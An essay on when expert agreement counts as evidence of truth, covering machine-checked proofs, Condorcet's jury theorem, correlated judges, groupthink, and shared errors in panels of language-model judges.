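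OpenAI's first formal statement of the theorem was a little too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The experts had turned part of their doubt into further conditions for the proof to meet, rather than only voting on whether the statement was good enough. They still had to agree that those conditions were the right ones.

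The blog Computational Complexity (2021) contrasted mathematics with software by noting that "for most math statements, what you want to prove is clear." This is true of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of it, made with the AI model Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean with no readable paper. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. The certification was quick because Mathlib, Lean's shared library, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent programs confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several checkers accepted the proof. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof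 of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, stresses that these checks don't explain the proof. Mathematicians accepted it before anyone understood it, which is almost the reverse of the process that De Millo and colleagues described.

Proof checkers can also be wrong. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you keep halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding one, you always reach 1. The proof checker Lean accepted it. Skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes an account by Lean's creator, who says that the disproof exploited a bug in the kernel and that the developers fixed it an hour after they received a report. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that a second, independent checker had also missed the error.

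Lean now comes with four extra checkers. One of them, con-leche, has a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction. But *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) notes that this proof assumes a standard set theory is consistent and was checked by Lean's official kernel, so we are still using one oracle to check another. Still, we have to take far less on trust than people did in Kempe's day. People have to agree on what the theorem should say and that several separately written programs are unlikely to share a fault, but they no longer have to agree that every step in a long argument is sound.

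### Acting without agreeing

People can act together without the single public answer that premise 3 requires. Suppose some residents of a town think that bacteria have got into the wells, and others doubt it. Boiling the water is worthwhile when p × h > c, or p > c/h, where p is the chance of contamination, h is the harm from drinking bad water and c is the cost of boiling it. If boiling costs each household $5 in fuel and trouble, and an illness would cost it $500, the threshold is 1 per cent. A resident who puts the chance at 5 per cent and another who puts it at 90 per cent should therefore both boil their water, and they don't need to settle their disagreement about the wells first.

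Replacing the wells, however, would cost $300 a household. That puts the threshold at 60 per cent, between the two residents' estimates, so they disagree about whether to do it. The town could still vote on what to do without settling the facts, as Rescher's two firms do in arbitration. And if each household can buy its own filter, the households don't have to act together.

A town might still want an agreed answer about the bacteria for two reasons. First, when people vote on what to do, their votes mix what they believe with what they want. A man who owns the land for the new wells may vote to dig them whatever he thinks of the old ones, and asking about the water separately makes this easier to notice. Second, some decisions require a finding of fact. A court can't order a factory to compensate the town for fouling its wells without finding that the factory fouled them.

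People acting together always need a decision, but they need a shared answer to the factual question in only two cases. The first is when their estimates fall on different sides of the threshold for acting and they want the facts to decide the matter. The second is when the decision itself has to state the facts.

### Who counts as qualified

Suppose three radiologists with equally good records look at the same X-ray, and two see a fracture. With no difference in their records, a patient who believed the third would be choosing by manner or reputation, or because she liked the answer. Combining the three readings at least uses everything they noticed, and under the right conditions a majority is also more likely to be correct than any one of its members. This is the case for premise 4, and I doubt anyone would seriously prefer to choose a radiologist at random.

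But premise 4 supports combining judgements in general, whether or not the judges agree. A two-to-one majority gives the patient a verdict without a consensus, and averaging estimates gives a verdict however divided the judges are. To support consensus in particular, the argument also needs the claim that a verdict deserves more trust the fewer judges dissent from it.

The deeper problem is deciding who counts as "similarly qualified". Other radiologists certified these three, and were themselves certified by still others. Astrologers can also certify one another, and a panel of qualified astrologers would agree that a person's birth chart reveals their character. An astronomer who rejects the panel relies on a different set of judges, and the astrologers can ask who appointed those judges. If we can identify qualified judges only by the agreement of other qualified judges, we have no way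 to identify the first ones.

We can avoid the regress for astrology by checking astrologers' judgments against known answers, so no panel has to vote on their qualifications. In a test the physicist Shawn Carlson published in *Nature* in 1985, astrologers received a person's birth chart and three personality profiles, one of which belonged to that person. They had expected to choose correctly at least half the time, but they were right about a third of the time, as they would have been by guessing. Radiologists' readings can sometimes be checked in a similar way, against what surgeons find when they operate.

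When there is no answer key, the parties to a dispute may still be able to agree on the judges before they know the verdict, as firms do when they choose an arbitrator. This doesn't show that the judges are good, but it stops each side from defining the experts as whoever agrees with it. On moral questions, people often can't agree even on the judges. Those who disagree about killing animals for food are likely to disagree about whether to ask philosophers, priests or farmers, and some would say that the question has no experts. The practical argument for consensus is weakest on such questions, although it seemed most needed there because they have no answer key.

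### Epistemic modesty

Even if a group should go by the agreement of qualified judges, that doesn't settle what one person should believe when her own reasoning leads her to disagree with them. The most useful dispute about this took place in 2017 among the "rationalists", a loose community of people interested in reasoning well, many of whom write on the online forum LessWrong.

In the essay *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty*, the British doctor Gregory Lewis argued that in most cases people should pay hardly any attention to which view they personally find most persuasive, and should adopt something like an idealised consensus of experts. One reason for this is symmetry. In an example from the philosopher David Christensen, two friends who have been right equally often in the past each work out their share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. The first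 can't reasonably say "I'm probably right, because I got $43", since the second could say the same about $45. Lewis treats a person's own opinion on any subject as one reading among many from instruments of varying quality, and gives it no extra weight for being her own.

In *Inadequate Equilibria*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky takes the opposing view, arguing that whether to trust an established view depends on whether the system behind it rewards people for being right. Traders who spot a mispriced share can make money by correcting the price, so an amateur shouldn't expect to beat the market. But the governors of the Bank of Japan didn't profit from setting good monetary policy. Yudkowsky had believed for years that their policy was far too tight, and he took Japan's better growth after the bank changed course in 2013 as a sign that he had been right. In his other main example,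 his partner had severe winter depression that the standard light box hadn't cured. He couldn't find a study of treatment with much more light, so he filled their home with bright bulbs, and it seemed to work.

He also rejects the symmetry argument as a general rule. A competent person who overrules the experts may still be able to tell that she is competent, even though a crank who overrules them feels just as confident. Dreamers often think they are awake, but we don't conclude that nobody who is awake can know it.

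Neither of his examples quite pits one person against the qualified judges. On monetary policy he sided with some economists against others, so the dispute was about whom to count as a qualified judge. With the light bulbs he could test the idea cheaply at home, so he only needed to know whether it was worth the price of the bulbs, not whether it would probably work. We also can't conclude much from two successes without knowing about the failures. Lewis doubted that rationalists had a good enough record to justify overruling experts as often as they did, and such a record seems the right thing to ask for.

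If everyone is modest and adopts the experts' view, and the experts adopt one another's, there are soon no separate judgements left to combine. Lewis deals with this by having people keep two estimates. The first is how things look to them, which they should report to others and can use to guide their research. The second takes everyone's judgement into account, and they should use it when they have to bet. A scientist can then spend years on an idea that she thinks is probably wrong. A test based on consensus ought to count only the first kind of estimate.

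People also know things that they can't prove to others. Jessica Taylor, replying to Yudkowsky on LessWrong, gives the example of seeing Bob steal your wallet. Your friends may not believe you, but you would be foolish not to watch your things more closely around him. Taylor describes modesty as deference to a "canonical perspective", a view that people can coordinate on and punish one another for leaving. In a comment on the post, Ryan Carey suggests that the right amount of deference depends on a person's goals. A shoemaker can mostly get by on received wisdom, while a researcher is paid to come up with ideas that nobody believes yet. Another commenter replies that this works for the shoemaker only in stable times, when the people supplying the received wisdom mean well.

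Lewis's argument seems to me the stronger one when a person has seen the same evidence as the experts but understands it less well, which is true of most people on most questions. Taylor's example shows that the argument doesn't extend to someone with further evidence. A public test has to use evidence that the public can examine, so that person may reasonably believe something else.

### The conclusion that survives

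The claim that agreement is the only workable test of truth on contested questions is too strong. People will be able to check the answers to some of these questions if they wait, and a cheap trial or a proof checker can already settle parts of others. People can also often act together without settling the question.

A weaker claim survives. When a group needs a public answer before anything can certify one, and the parties can identify qualified judges without first checking their opinions, the judges' combined judgement is the best default. The group should trust it more the closer the judges come to agreeing for reasons that depend on the facts, and should drop it when something better is available.

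Premise 2 also applies to consensus itself. If a test yields a public result only when people can judge that it was done properly, outsiders need to see who the judges were and how they reached their verdict. The Yang–Mills committee caused a good deal of controversy by keeping OpenAI's proof materials to itself while it reviewed them. On 25 November, Douglas and colleagues still defended a short delay for checking, but conceded that a policy of delay "should not be set by the group that applies it", and released everything they had.

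## Why agreement counts as evidence, and how dependence between judges weakens it

Suppose a judge correctly answers 60 per cent of yes-or-no questions of some kind, whichever answer is true. Her opinion on a new question is weak evidence. If both answers seemed equally likely beforehand, her "yes" makes the odds 60 to 40 in favour, or 1.5 to 1. Each further judge of the same quality who separately reaches the same answer multiplies the odds by another 1.5, so after eleven such judges they are about 86 to 1. Agreement can therefore be strong evidence even when each judge is only slightly reliable and nothing can certify the answer. But this calculation holds only if the judges' errors are independent, and in practice they are usually correlated.

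### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out in 1785 how much a majority vote gains from extra judges. He made two assumptions. Competence: every judge has the same probability p of being right, and p is greater than one half. Independence: given the truth, one judge's error makes another judge's error no more likely. If an odd number n of judges vote, the probability that the majority is right is

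P(n) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, adding up every k greater than n/2.

Here k is the number of judges who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges out of n. With three judges and p = 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two are right with probability 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time. With 11 judges it is right about 75 per cent of the time, and with 101 about 98 per cent. The majority's accuracy approaches 100 per cent as the panel grows, because the share of judges who are right settles near 60 per cent, which is a majority.

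The theorem also works in reverse. If p is 0.4, a panel of 101 is right only about 2 per cent of the time.

The 98 per cent is an average over all the possible votes of a panel of 101, and a narrow vote deserves much less trust. Each "no" cancels a "yes", so a vote of 51 to 50 is only as reliable as a single judge, who is right 60 per cent of the time. When judges are independent, a verdict therefore deserves more trust the fewer dissenters there are. The practical argument for consensus depended on this but didn't establish it.

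It also matters that the judges are about equally good. If two judges who are right 60 per cent of the time join one who is right 90 per cent of the time, their majority is right only 79 per cent of the time. (Giving the best judge more weight would help, if anyone knew who that was.)

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, calculate that 100,000 voters who are each right 51 per cent of the time would reach the right answer with a probability of about 0.99999999987. Nobody thinks real electorates are this good at yes-or-no questions of fact, so something must be wrong with the assumptions, and Dietrich and Spiekermann attribute the problem to the assumption that voters judge independently.

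### Judges who copy one source

Suppose the judges all read a newspaper that is also right 60 per cent of the time. On a random 30 per cent of questions they all copy the newspaper, and on the rest they judge separately. A panel of any size is then right on only 60 per cent of the copied questions, so even if it is right on all the others, its accuracy can't exceed 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88.

The result is even worse if each judge decides separately whether to copy the newspaper, with a 30 per cent chance of copying each time. When the newspaper is right, each judge is right with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. When it is wrong, that probability falls to 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Since 0.72 is above one half and 0.42 is below it, the majority of a large panel will almost certainly agree with the newspaper, whether it is right or wrong. The panel is therefore only as accurate as the newspaper,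 even though about 70 per cent of its members judge independently on any question.

| Number of judges | No copying | All copy together on 30% of questions | Each copies with a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 71% | 68% |
| 101 | 98% | 87% | 62% |
| No limit | 100% | 88% | 60% |

In the last column, a panel of 101 judges does worse than a panel of 11, because a small panel sometimes outvotes a mistaken newspaper by luck and a large one hardly ever does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) traces this "opinion leader" model to work by Boland, Proschan and Tong in 1989. A very large panel can still overrule a mistaken leader if the chance of copying is below 1 − 1/(2p), where p is the chance that a judge is right. This limit rises from about 17 per cent for judges who are right 60 per cent of the time to about 44 per cent for judges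 who are right 90 per cent of the time.

### Shared causes, and a repaired theorem

Judges can make the same mistakes without copying one another. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that asks a panel of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and stops them from talking to one another. The economists have all read the same figures, which make the banks look healthier than they are. They have learned the same theories, and may have the same mistaken idea of how risky certain securities are. Weather that gives them all a headache can also make them err together.

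A secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but it doesn't remove causes that the votes share. If one economist got it wrong, we have some reason to suspect that the figures they all used were misleading, and so to expect that the others got it wrong too. When economists also defer to a famous colleague, direct copying makes their judgments even more dependent.

Dietrich and Spiekermann repair the theorem by redefining both assumptions. They define independence relative to the "problem", which includes the true answer and everything that influences more than one judge. Once we hold the figures, the theories and the weather fixed, learning that one economist is wrong doesn't help us predict whether another is. This kind of independence is much easier to believe in than Condorcet's.

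Condorcet's idea of competence is too weak when problems vary in difficulty. Suppose each economist has a 0.99 probability of being right on the easy half of problems and a 0.49 probability on the difficult half. One economist is then right 74 per cent of the time. The majority of a huge panel is almost certain to be right on the easy problems and wrong on the difficult ones, so it is right only half the time, less often than one economist.

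Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore require judges to face problems they are good at more often than problems that mislead them. More exactly, for any amount ε, the judges' chance of being right must be ½ + ε at least as often as it is ½ − ε. For instance, problems on which they are 70 per cent reliable must come up at least as often as problems on which they are 30 per cent reliable. (The economists in the example fail this requirement, because they are often 49 per cent reliable and never 51 per cent.) Larger panels then do at least as well as smaller ones, but their accuracy levels off at

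Pr(c > ½) + ½ × Pr(c = ½),

where c is the judges' chance of being right on the problem they face. If 80 per cent of problems are easy and 20 per cent are difficult, no panel can be right more than 80 per cent of the time.

This is a sound reason to prefer large panels to small ones, but a weak reason to trust any particular consensus. Suppose that 95 per cent of a very large panel expect a recession. Luck can't explain that vote, so either economists are right 95 per cent of the time on problems like this one, or they are wrong 95 per cent of the time. If a recession was as likely as not beforehand, the odds that they are right depend only on how often each kind of problem comes up, and the repaired theorem requires only that the kind that misleads them be no more common than the other. Asking more economists wouldn't change those odds. We would need to know how often evidence that convinced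 nearly every economist has turned out to be misleading, and we can't learn that from the vote.

### Leaders and followers

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson who knows too little to judge a question herself can choose between experts who contradict each other. He argues that having more supporters is not always a reason to trust one expert over another. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, a thousand of them are no better evidence than the guru alone.

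We can put the point in terms of odds. Let H be the disputed claim, L the fact that the leader accepts it, and F the fact that a follower accepts it too. Then

P(L and F | H) / P(L and F | not H) = [P(L | H) / P(L | not H)] × [P(F | L and H) / P(F | L and not H)].

The first bracket measures how strongly the leader's opinion supports the claim, and the second measures how much support the follower's agreement adds. A follower who is equally likely to agree with the leader whether the claim is true or false contributes a factor of 1. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

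A follower doesn't have to be fully independent to add evidence. Suppose she would go along with 95 per cent of the leader's true claims but only 80 per cent of the false ones, because she sometimes notices a mistake. Her agreement then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. If ten followers like her check separately and all agree, they multiply the odds by about 5.6.

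The philosopher David Coady objected in 2006 that even an uncritical follower can add evidence, because she may have been careful about whom to follow. Someone who believes everything her doctor tells her may have picked the doctor well. Coady has a point, but her trust is then evidence of the doctor's competence, and dependence weakens that evidence too. If a thousand patients chose the doctor because of one newspaper's ranking, their choices together provide about as much evidence as the ranking alone.

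In a 2013 essay, Jennifer Lackey doubted that pure echoes are common. She argued that most people who take an expert's word stay alert to signs that the expert is careless or dishonest, and would stop believing the expert if they found any. This seems right about scientists, who can lose their reputations by repeating a colleague's error. Lackey gives a reason to think that the follower's factor is usually above 1, but this doesn't refute Goldman's argument, because an outsider still has to find out how far above 1 it is.

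### Pettit against counting heads

The philosopher Philip Pettit has a worry that would arise even if every judge were independent. *When to Defer to Majority Testimony — and When Not* (Pettit, 2007) begins with a case in which you think you saw a car go through a red light. If most of the other bystanders, who were as well placed as you and just as impartial, say the light was green, you should probably defer to them. Pettit thinks you should treat a question like whether abortion is wrong differently, because your answer is tied to many of your other beliefs. If you defer to the majority on one belief after another, you may end up contradicting yourself.

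Someone who adopts the majority view on every question can end up with inconsistent beliefs, even if every judge is consistent. Suppose three judges consider whether a defendant did a certain thing, whether doing it is illegal, and therefore whether he broke the law. Ann answers yes to all three. Bob thinks that he did it but that it is legal. Carol thinks that it is illegal but that he didn't do it. A majority then believes that he did it, and a majority believes that it is illegal, but a majority also believes that he didn't break the law. In *No Testimonial Route to Consensus* (2006), Pettit concludes that deferring to majorities has serious problems even where Condorcet's theorem applies.

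Pettit suggested deferring only to supermajorities. Christian List shows in *When to defer to supermajority testimony* that this can produce contradictions too, but that the larger the supermajority, the more statements a contradiction must involve. Suppose more than two-thirds of a group of consistent people accept each of three statements. Fewer than a third reject any one of them, so those who reject at least one can't make up the whole group. Somebody must accept all three, which means the three are compatible. In the same way, if more than 95 per cent accept each statement on a list, no 20 of them can contradict one another, though 21 might. This gives consensus an advantage over a bare majority that doesn't depend on the judges' competence.

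Pettit's argument works against the rule "believe whatever most people believe". It is much weaker against treating other people's opinions as evidence, which can make a claim more probable without obliging anyone to accept it. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), in *Social Epistemology*, note that if each person's probabilities are coherent, the group's averages are coherent too. Averaging the three judges' answers gives a probability of two-thirds for "he did it", two-thirds for "it is illegal" and one-third for both together, and these probabilities are consistent.

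### N-rays, and why 95 can beat 100

In 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist in Nancy, announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, which turned out not to exist. The rays supposedly made a faint spark slightly brighter, and observers had to judge the brightness by eye in a dark room. Several other French physicists soon reported that they had seen the effect, while many physicists abroad looked for it and saw nothing. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory and, in the dark, quietly removed the prism that was supposed to spread the rays into a spectrum, but Blondlot went on reading off the spectrum as before.

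In *Consensus versus Unanimity*, Dellsén uses N-rays as an example of a bandwagon and thinks Blondlot's standing presumably started it. If agreement can come about this way, complete agreement should make an outsider a little suspicious. Experts who think for themselves make mistakes, so on a hard question a few will usually reject even a true theory, whereas no one dissents if they all simply join the majority.

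To turn this into a calculation, Dellsén defines "groupthink", G, as the hypothesis that once a majority had accepted a theory T, virtually all the other experts adopted it uncritically. The layperson already knows that some majority accepts T. She now learns exactly how many experts do, which we can call E. The support that E gives to T is

log { [P(E | G) × P(G) + P(E | T, not G) × P(not G)] / [P(E | G) × P(G) + P(E | not T, not G) × P(not G)] }.

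If groupthink adds support for the theory, that extra support doesn't depend on whether the theory is true, so the same groupthink term appears on the top and bottom of the fraction. The larger this term is compared with the others, the closer the fraction gets to 1, and the less the layperson learns.

In Dellsén's example, at least 51 of 100 experts are known to accept a theory, and a layperson gives groupthink a probability of 1 per cent. Without groupthink, each of the other 49 has a 90 per cent chance of accepting the theory if it is true and a 10 per cent chance if it is false. With groupthink, near-total agreement is more likely than a modest majority. On these assumptions, support for the theory peaks when 95 experts accept it, and agreement among all 100 supports it only about as much as agreement among 86.

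A rough calculation shows why a 1 per cent suspicion of groupthink can matter. Suppose, purely for illustration, that groupthink would produce 100 acceptances a fifth of the time and exactly 95 a twentieth of the time. If the theory is true and the experts think for themselves, exactly 95 will accept it about 18 per cent of the time, but all 100 will do so only about 0.6 per cent of the time. Unanimity is so unlikely without groupthink that even a remote chance of groupthink is a serious rival explanation. With these numbers, learning that 95 accept the theory multiplies the odds in its favour by about 370, while learning that all 100 do multiplies them by about 4.

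Dellsén also proves when this happens in general. If experts who think for themselves would almost never come to agree on a false theory, 95 acceptances support the theory more than 100 exactly when

P(95 | T, not G) / P(100 | T, not G) > P(95 | G) / P(100 | G).

The result can hold only if a little dissent is more likely among independent experts judging a true theory than under groupthink. Groupthink may also tend to leave a few dissenters, as long as independent experts would leave them more often.

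Dellsén answers two objections to his proof. The first is that it unrealistically sets the chance of independent agreement on a false theory to zero. He replies that the chance is tiny in cases like his example, and that scientists routinely ignore tiny quantities to see which factors matter. The second is that laypeople usually know something about the subject besides what the experts think. He replies that the experts normally know it too, and are better at judging what it shows.

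More seriously, the result depends heavily on how reliable the experts are. If their reliability is 99 per cent instead of 90, with a 1 per cent chance of accepting a false theory, and the rest of the rough calculation stays the same, independent experts would be unanimous about a true theory 61 per cent of the time. Unanimity would then multiply the odds by about 300, while 95 acceptances would hardly change them. Dellsén does exclude matters on which nobody would expect experts to be wrong, such as the roundness of the earth. But a layperson may not know whether the experts on a question are 90 or 99 per cent reliable, and if she doesn't, she can't tell whether a few dissenters should reassure her.

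The calculation also assumes that without groupthink the experts err independently, but the example of the economists in 2007 gives reason to doubt this. Suppose that, if the theory is false, there is a 1 per cent chance that the shared evidence is misleading enough to give each of the other experts a 90 per cent chance of accepting the theory. At the original 90 per cent reliability, 95 acceptances then multiply the odds by about 80 rather than 370. That is still stronger evidence than unanimity, but most of the extra support is gone.

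Dellsén applies the argument to global warming. In a well-known survey of climate science abstracts, 97.1 per cent of those that took a position endorsed human-caused warming, and he thinks this is plausibly better evidence than 100 per cent would have been. Whether he is right depends on where the dissent comes from. A critic whom an oil company pays to object would do so even if all the other scientists were following the crowd, so his dissent doesn't show that they reached their views independently. N-rays are an awkward case for the same reason, because Blondlot had plenty of critics, mostly outside France, but their dissent didn't make the French reports any more independent of each other.

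### Polling and discussion

For a while, the best-known experiment on independent judgment suggested that judges should vote without talking to one another. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and three colleagues in Zurich asked 144 students to estimate quantities such as Switzerland's population density and the number of murders it recorded in a year. Each student answered every question five times. Students who saw others' estimates between rounds gave increasingly similar answers and became more confident, but the group as a whole did not become more accurate. An outsider who saw only the final answers would have taken their similarity as a sign of accuracy.

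Later experiments had different results. In 2017 Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola ran a similar task online with more than 1,300 people. When each person saw the average answer of a few neighbours in a network, the group's average became more accurate, because people who were far off tended to revise their answers more than people who were close. When everyone was connected to the same central person instead, the group's average moved towards that person's answer, and improved only if that answer lay in the direction of the truth. The central person was a shared influence, like the newspaper in the earlier example, but also took part in the task.

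In 2018, Joaquin Navajas and colleagues reported an experiment in which more than 5,000 people in Buenos Aires estimated quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They first answered alone, then many of them discussed some of the questions in groups of five and agreed on an answer. The average of four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers. The members of each group had pooled what they knew, but the groups hadn't talked to each other, so averaging could still cancel out some of their errors.

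These results fit the account of deliberation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. When judges explain their reasons, each gains the others' sources of information, so their opinions become more alike but take more into account. On Condorcet's assumptions, discussion seems unwise because it gives up independence, and a large enough panel would be right without it. On the repaired theorem, discussion can be worthwhile. A large panel can be right on no more than the share of problems on which its members are competent, and discussion may raise that share by turning misleading problems into easy ones.

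Dietrich and Spiekermann describe research in which groups spent too long on what most members already knew and neglected facts that only one or two could have contributed. Sometimes the people who knew those facts kept quiet because they expected an argument. Dellsén notes that the pressure to conform is strongest when everyone else agrees and drops sharply once one other person dissents.

So agreement after a discussion is a different kind of evidence from agreement between strangers. Twelve jurors who have talked for three days are more like one well-informed judge than twelve separate ones, and the value of their agreement depends on the quality of the discussion rather than the number of jurors. A group can get some of both kinds of evidence by keeping a record of what each member thought before they talked. This is close to Lewis's advice, in the dispute over epistemic modesty, to keep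 a separate note of how things look to you before you take account of anyone else.

### How often language models make the same mistake

Dependence between human experts is hard to measure because few of them will answer thousands of questions. AI language models can answer that many, and people already use panels of them to grade answers and settle factual questions, hoping that models from different companies will catch one another's errors.

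Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions with known answers. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, it happened 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent for guessing. Models from the same company shared more of their errors. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies, so replacing weak judges with better ones may make a panel less independent.

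Forecasts show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. The correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that their errors rose and fell exactly together. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts such correlations into a number of independent votes, using a formula from survey statistics:

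effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6. The panel was right on 72 per cent of items, about the same as its best member, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. Asking the models to reason step by step made them slightly more alike.

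All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9.1 per cent of those unanimous answers were wrong. Kohli estimates that the figure would have been about 0.02 per cent if the models had been independent. "Wrong" here means that the models disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators, so this test compares one consensus with another. But the panel was also worth only about two independent votes on a different test that had fixed correct answers. Simulated panels of human annotators were worth four to six. That comparison is rough, because Kohli drew the human answers from pooled labels rather than following particular people.

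A majority vote can reject a correct answer that some of the judges gave. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of its questions. The majority was right on only 84.3 per cent, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. But identifying the best model requires an answer key, and a contested question doesn't have one.

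*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) examines the worst case, in which every judge is wrong at once and no vote, however weighted, can produce the right answer. On a set of 330 competition mathematics problems, all 67 models tested failed on the same 17, or 5.2 per cent, whereas a standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models had predicted only 2.3 per cent. Seventeen is a small number, though, and a mistake in the answer key would also look like a failure by every model.

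The correlations couldn't have settled the matter anyway, because how often pairs of judges err together doesn't determine how often the whole group does. Suppose three judges are each wrong half the time, and any two of them err independently of each other. If all three are fully independent, they will all be wrong on one question in eight. But the same pairwise facts also allow all three to be wrong on a quarter of questions, or never. Someone could check every pair of experts in a field, find no correlation between their errors, and still not know how often all of them are wrong.

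## Telling a consensus that reflects knowledge from mere agreement

Outsiders can seldom measure how often experts err together, but they can ask why the experts agree. In *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), Miller treats answering this question as an inference to the best explanation. Someone who hears squeaking in the kitchen and finds chewed cheese and a small hole under the cupboard concludes that there is a mouse, because a mouse best explains all three. Similarly, if the best explanation of a consensus is that the experts know the answer, outsiders have a reason to accept that answer even though they can't check it. Miller calls such a consensus knowledge-based.

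Agreement among experts can often be explained by something other than shared knowledge. In 1956 leading American geneticists signed a National Academy of Sciences report on the biological effects of atomic radiation. They disagreed considerably about what dose was safe, but according to the philosopher John Beatty they hid this, partly because they feared that physicists would take over the subject and partly because they thought the public would cope badly with uncertainty. Miller calls this kind of agreement non-cognitive, because the experts would have presented it whatever the truth was.

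Experts can also be right by luck, like someone who reads the correct time off a stopped watch. Or they can suffer what Miller calls epistemic misfortune, in which they do their best but the evidence misleads them or they share a prejudice that none is likely to notice. The economists who all read the same flattering bank figures in 2007 would be an example.

In all these cases, the experts' agreement is no better evidence than agreement among a guru's followers, although the claim may still be true and the experts may have excellent arguments for it.

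### A consensus as a controlled experiment

Aviezer Tucker argued in 2003 that if a consensus is uncoerced, "uniquely heterogeneous" and large enough, shared knowledge is the best explanation for it. He holds that there is no consensus while any expert dissents.

Soviet biologists risked the Gulag if they rejected Trofim Lysenko's theory of heredity, so their support for it was no evidence about heredity. Milder pressure is harder to detect. A funding agency can bring about a consensus without changing any scientist's mind if it can decide whose research gets done. Turner (2024) notes in *Tacit Coercion* that people often think nobody can coerce a belief, but this kind of pressure doesn't require coercing one.

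A group is uniquely heterogeneous if its members have nothing in common, apart from knowledge, that would explain why they agree. For instance, they don't share an employer, an ideology or a financial interest. Tucker compares this to a controlled experiment. If patients who differ in age, diet and everything else that matters all recover after taking a drug, the drug probably cured them. The group has to be large because three very different people can easily agree by chance.

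### Ulcers, and biases that happen to agree

The philosopher Miriam Solomon had already argued, in *Social Empiricism* (2001), that unrelated influences often push scientists to the same conclusion. One likes a theory because it is simple, another because it suits his religion, and a third because she is proud of having defended it for years. They share no single bias, so the group could pass Tucker's test even though the evidence had little to do with their agreement.

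Tucker thought this far too unlikely. Let C be the consensus, K the hypothesis that the experts know the answer, and B₁ to Bₙ the biases of n different subgroups. On Tucker's reading, Solomon needs it to be true that

P(C | B₁) × P(C | B₂) × … × P(C | Bₙ) > P(C | K).

The left side shrinks quickly as the number of subgroups grows. If ten subgroups each have an even chance of settling on a particular view, all ten will do so about one time in a thousand.

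Miller replies that biases often point the same way. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. Bacteria cause most of them, and in 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria to persuade his colleagues. Miller gives several separate reasons the mistake lasted. A prominent scientist had published what looked like a definitive refutation of the bacterial theory in 1954, and the theory's supporters had much lower standing than he did. Accepted physiology suggested that the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in. Drug companies earned more from medicines that patients had to keep taking than they would from a single course of antibiotics.

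He also doubts that P(C | K) is high. People who each know the answer may still fail to agree because they misunderstand or dislike one another.

His most effective point is that Tucker's product gives the chance of complete agreement, which is low anyway. If 100 people are each 95 per cent likely to accept a claim, the chance that all of them accept it is only 0.6 per cent, but the chance that at least 90 do is about 99 per cent. Tucker has since conceded that his argument works only against unanimity and that separate causes could well produce a weaker but still striking agreement.

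But Miller's arithmetic assumes that each person is already very likely to accept the claim. Suppose a view counts as a consensus when at least nine of ten biased subgroups favour it. If each has a 90 per cent chance of favouring it, this happens about 74 per cent of the time. If each has an even chance, it happens about 1 per cent of the time. Accidental agreement is therefore a serious alternative to knowledge as an explanation of consensus only when there is some reason to think the biases favour the same view. It is disputed whether they did in the case of ulcers. The philosopher Paul Thagard thinks the acid theory survived because the bacterial theory didn't fit the rest of the evidence until the mid-1980s, in which case doctors were mostly unlucky.

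Tucker's inequality also leaves out how plausible each explanation was to begin with. If B is the hypothesis that bias produced the consensus, then

P(K | C) / P(B | C) = [P(C | K) / P(C | B)] × [P(K) / P(B)].

When experts have an obvious motive for bias and little opportunity to find out the truth, an outsider should consider bias the more likely explanation for their agreement, even if knowledge would be just as likely to produce it.

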